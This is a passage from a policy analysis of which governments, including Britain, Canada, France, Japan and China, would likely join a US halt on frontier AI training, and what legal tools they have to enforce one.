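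The members of a shared project would also have to agree on a location, a leader and rules for using the model. Europe's joint laboratory involves only seven governments, yet it took most of 2026 to launch and did so without a director. In a halt of a year or two, Mistral with extra public money would probably achieve more than a new alliance. An alliance makes more sense if its members expect the halt to last a decade.

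### Which governments would join a halt?

Governments have said little publicly about joining an American halt, and most of the evidence is indirect. In November 2023, at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States, China, Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out shared thresholds for severe risks. China did not sign that statement, and neither document committed anyone to stop training.

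Official attitudes have since become more competitive. In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. The British government objected that the declaration did not adequately address global governance and national security, so its refusal is poor evidence of how Britain would respond to a halt meant to prevent a catastrophe. France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada have put money into national or shared developers in 2026 and present these projects as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers. A government that has just told voters the country needs its own AI would find it awkward to close its project because US policy had changed.

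Britain and Canada seem the most likely to join a US halt, judging by their security ties with the United States and the influence of their safety researchers. Joining would require little of either, since Britain's strongest laboratory would already have stopped and Cohere builds small models. The Emirates depend on Washington for chips and air defence, so they would probably follow if Washington insisted. Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection, but their decisions would also depend on what China did. France has the strongest reason to continue, because Mistral would gain the most from a company-wide halt. India has little frontier work to stop, and a ban on very large training runs would barely affect its present projects.

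Most governments would need new laws to make a halt binding at home. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that only 22 per cent of their provisions on general-purpose AI were legally binding. Outside the EU, none of the twenty requires developers to evaluate their models. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict or recall a model that carries systemic risk, but gives it no obvious power to forbid training before a model reaches the market. Governments could act faster by refusing money, electricity or access to public computers. That would be enough to stop Noetra or the joint laboratory, but perhaps not Mistral.

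China's decision would influence all of them. mtslive notes that Chinese leaders have spoken against "new historical injustices" in AI, which suggests they would resist any deal that fixed an American lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. By Amodei's standard, a French or Japanese company that carried on would not prevent an American halt. Demis Hassabis sets a stricter condition. He would support a pause only if other countries and companies joined it, and Mistral alone could keep that condition from being met.
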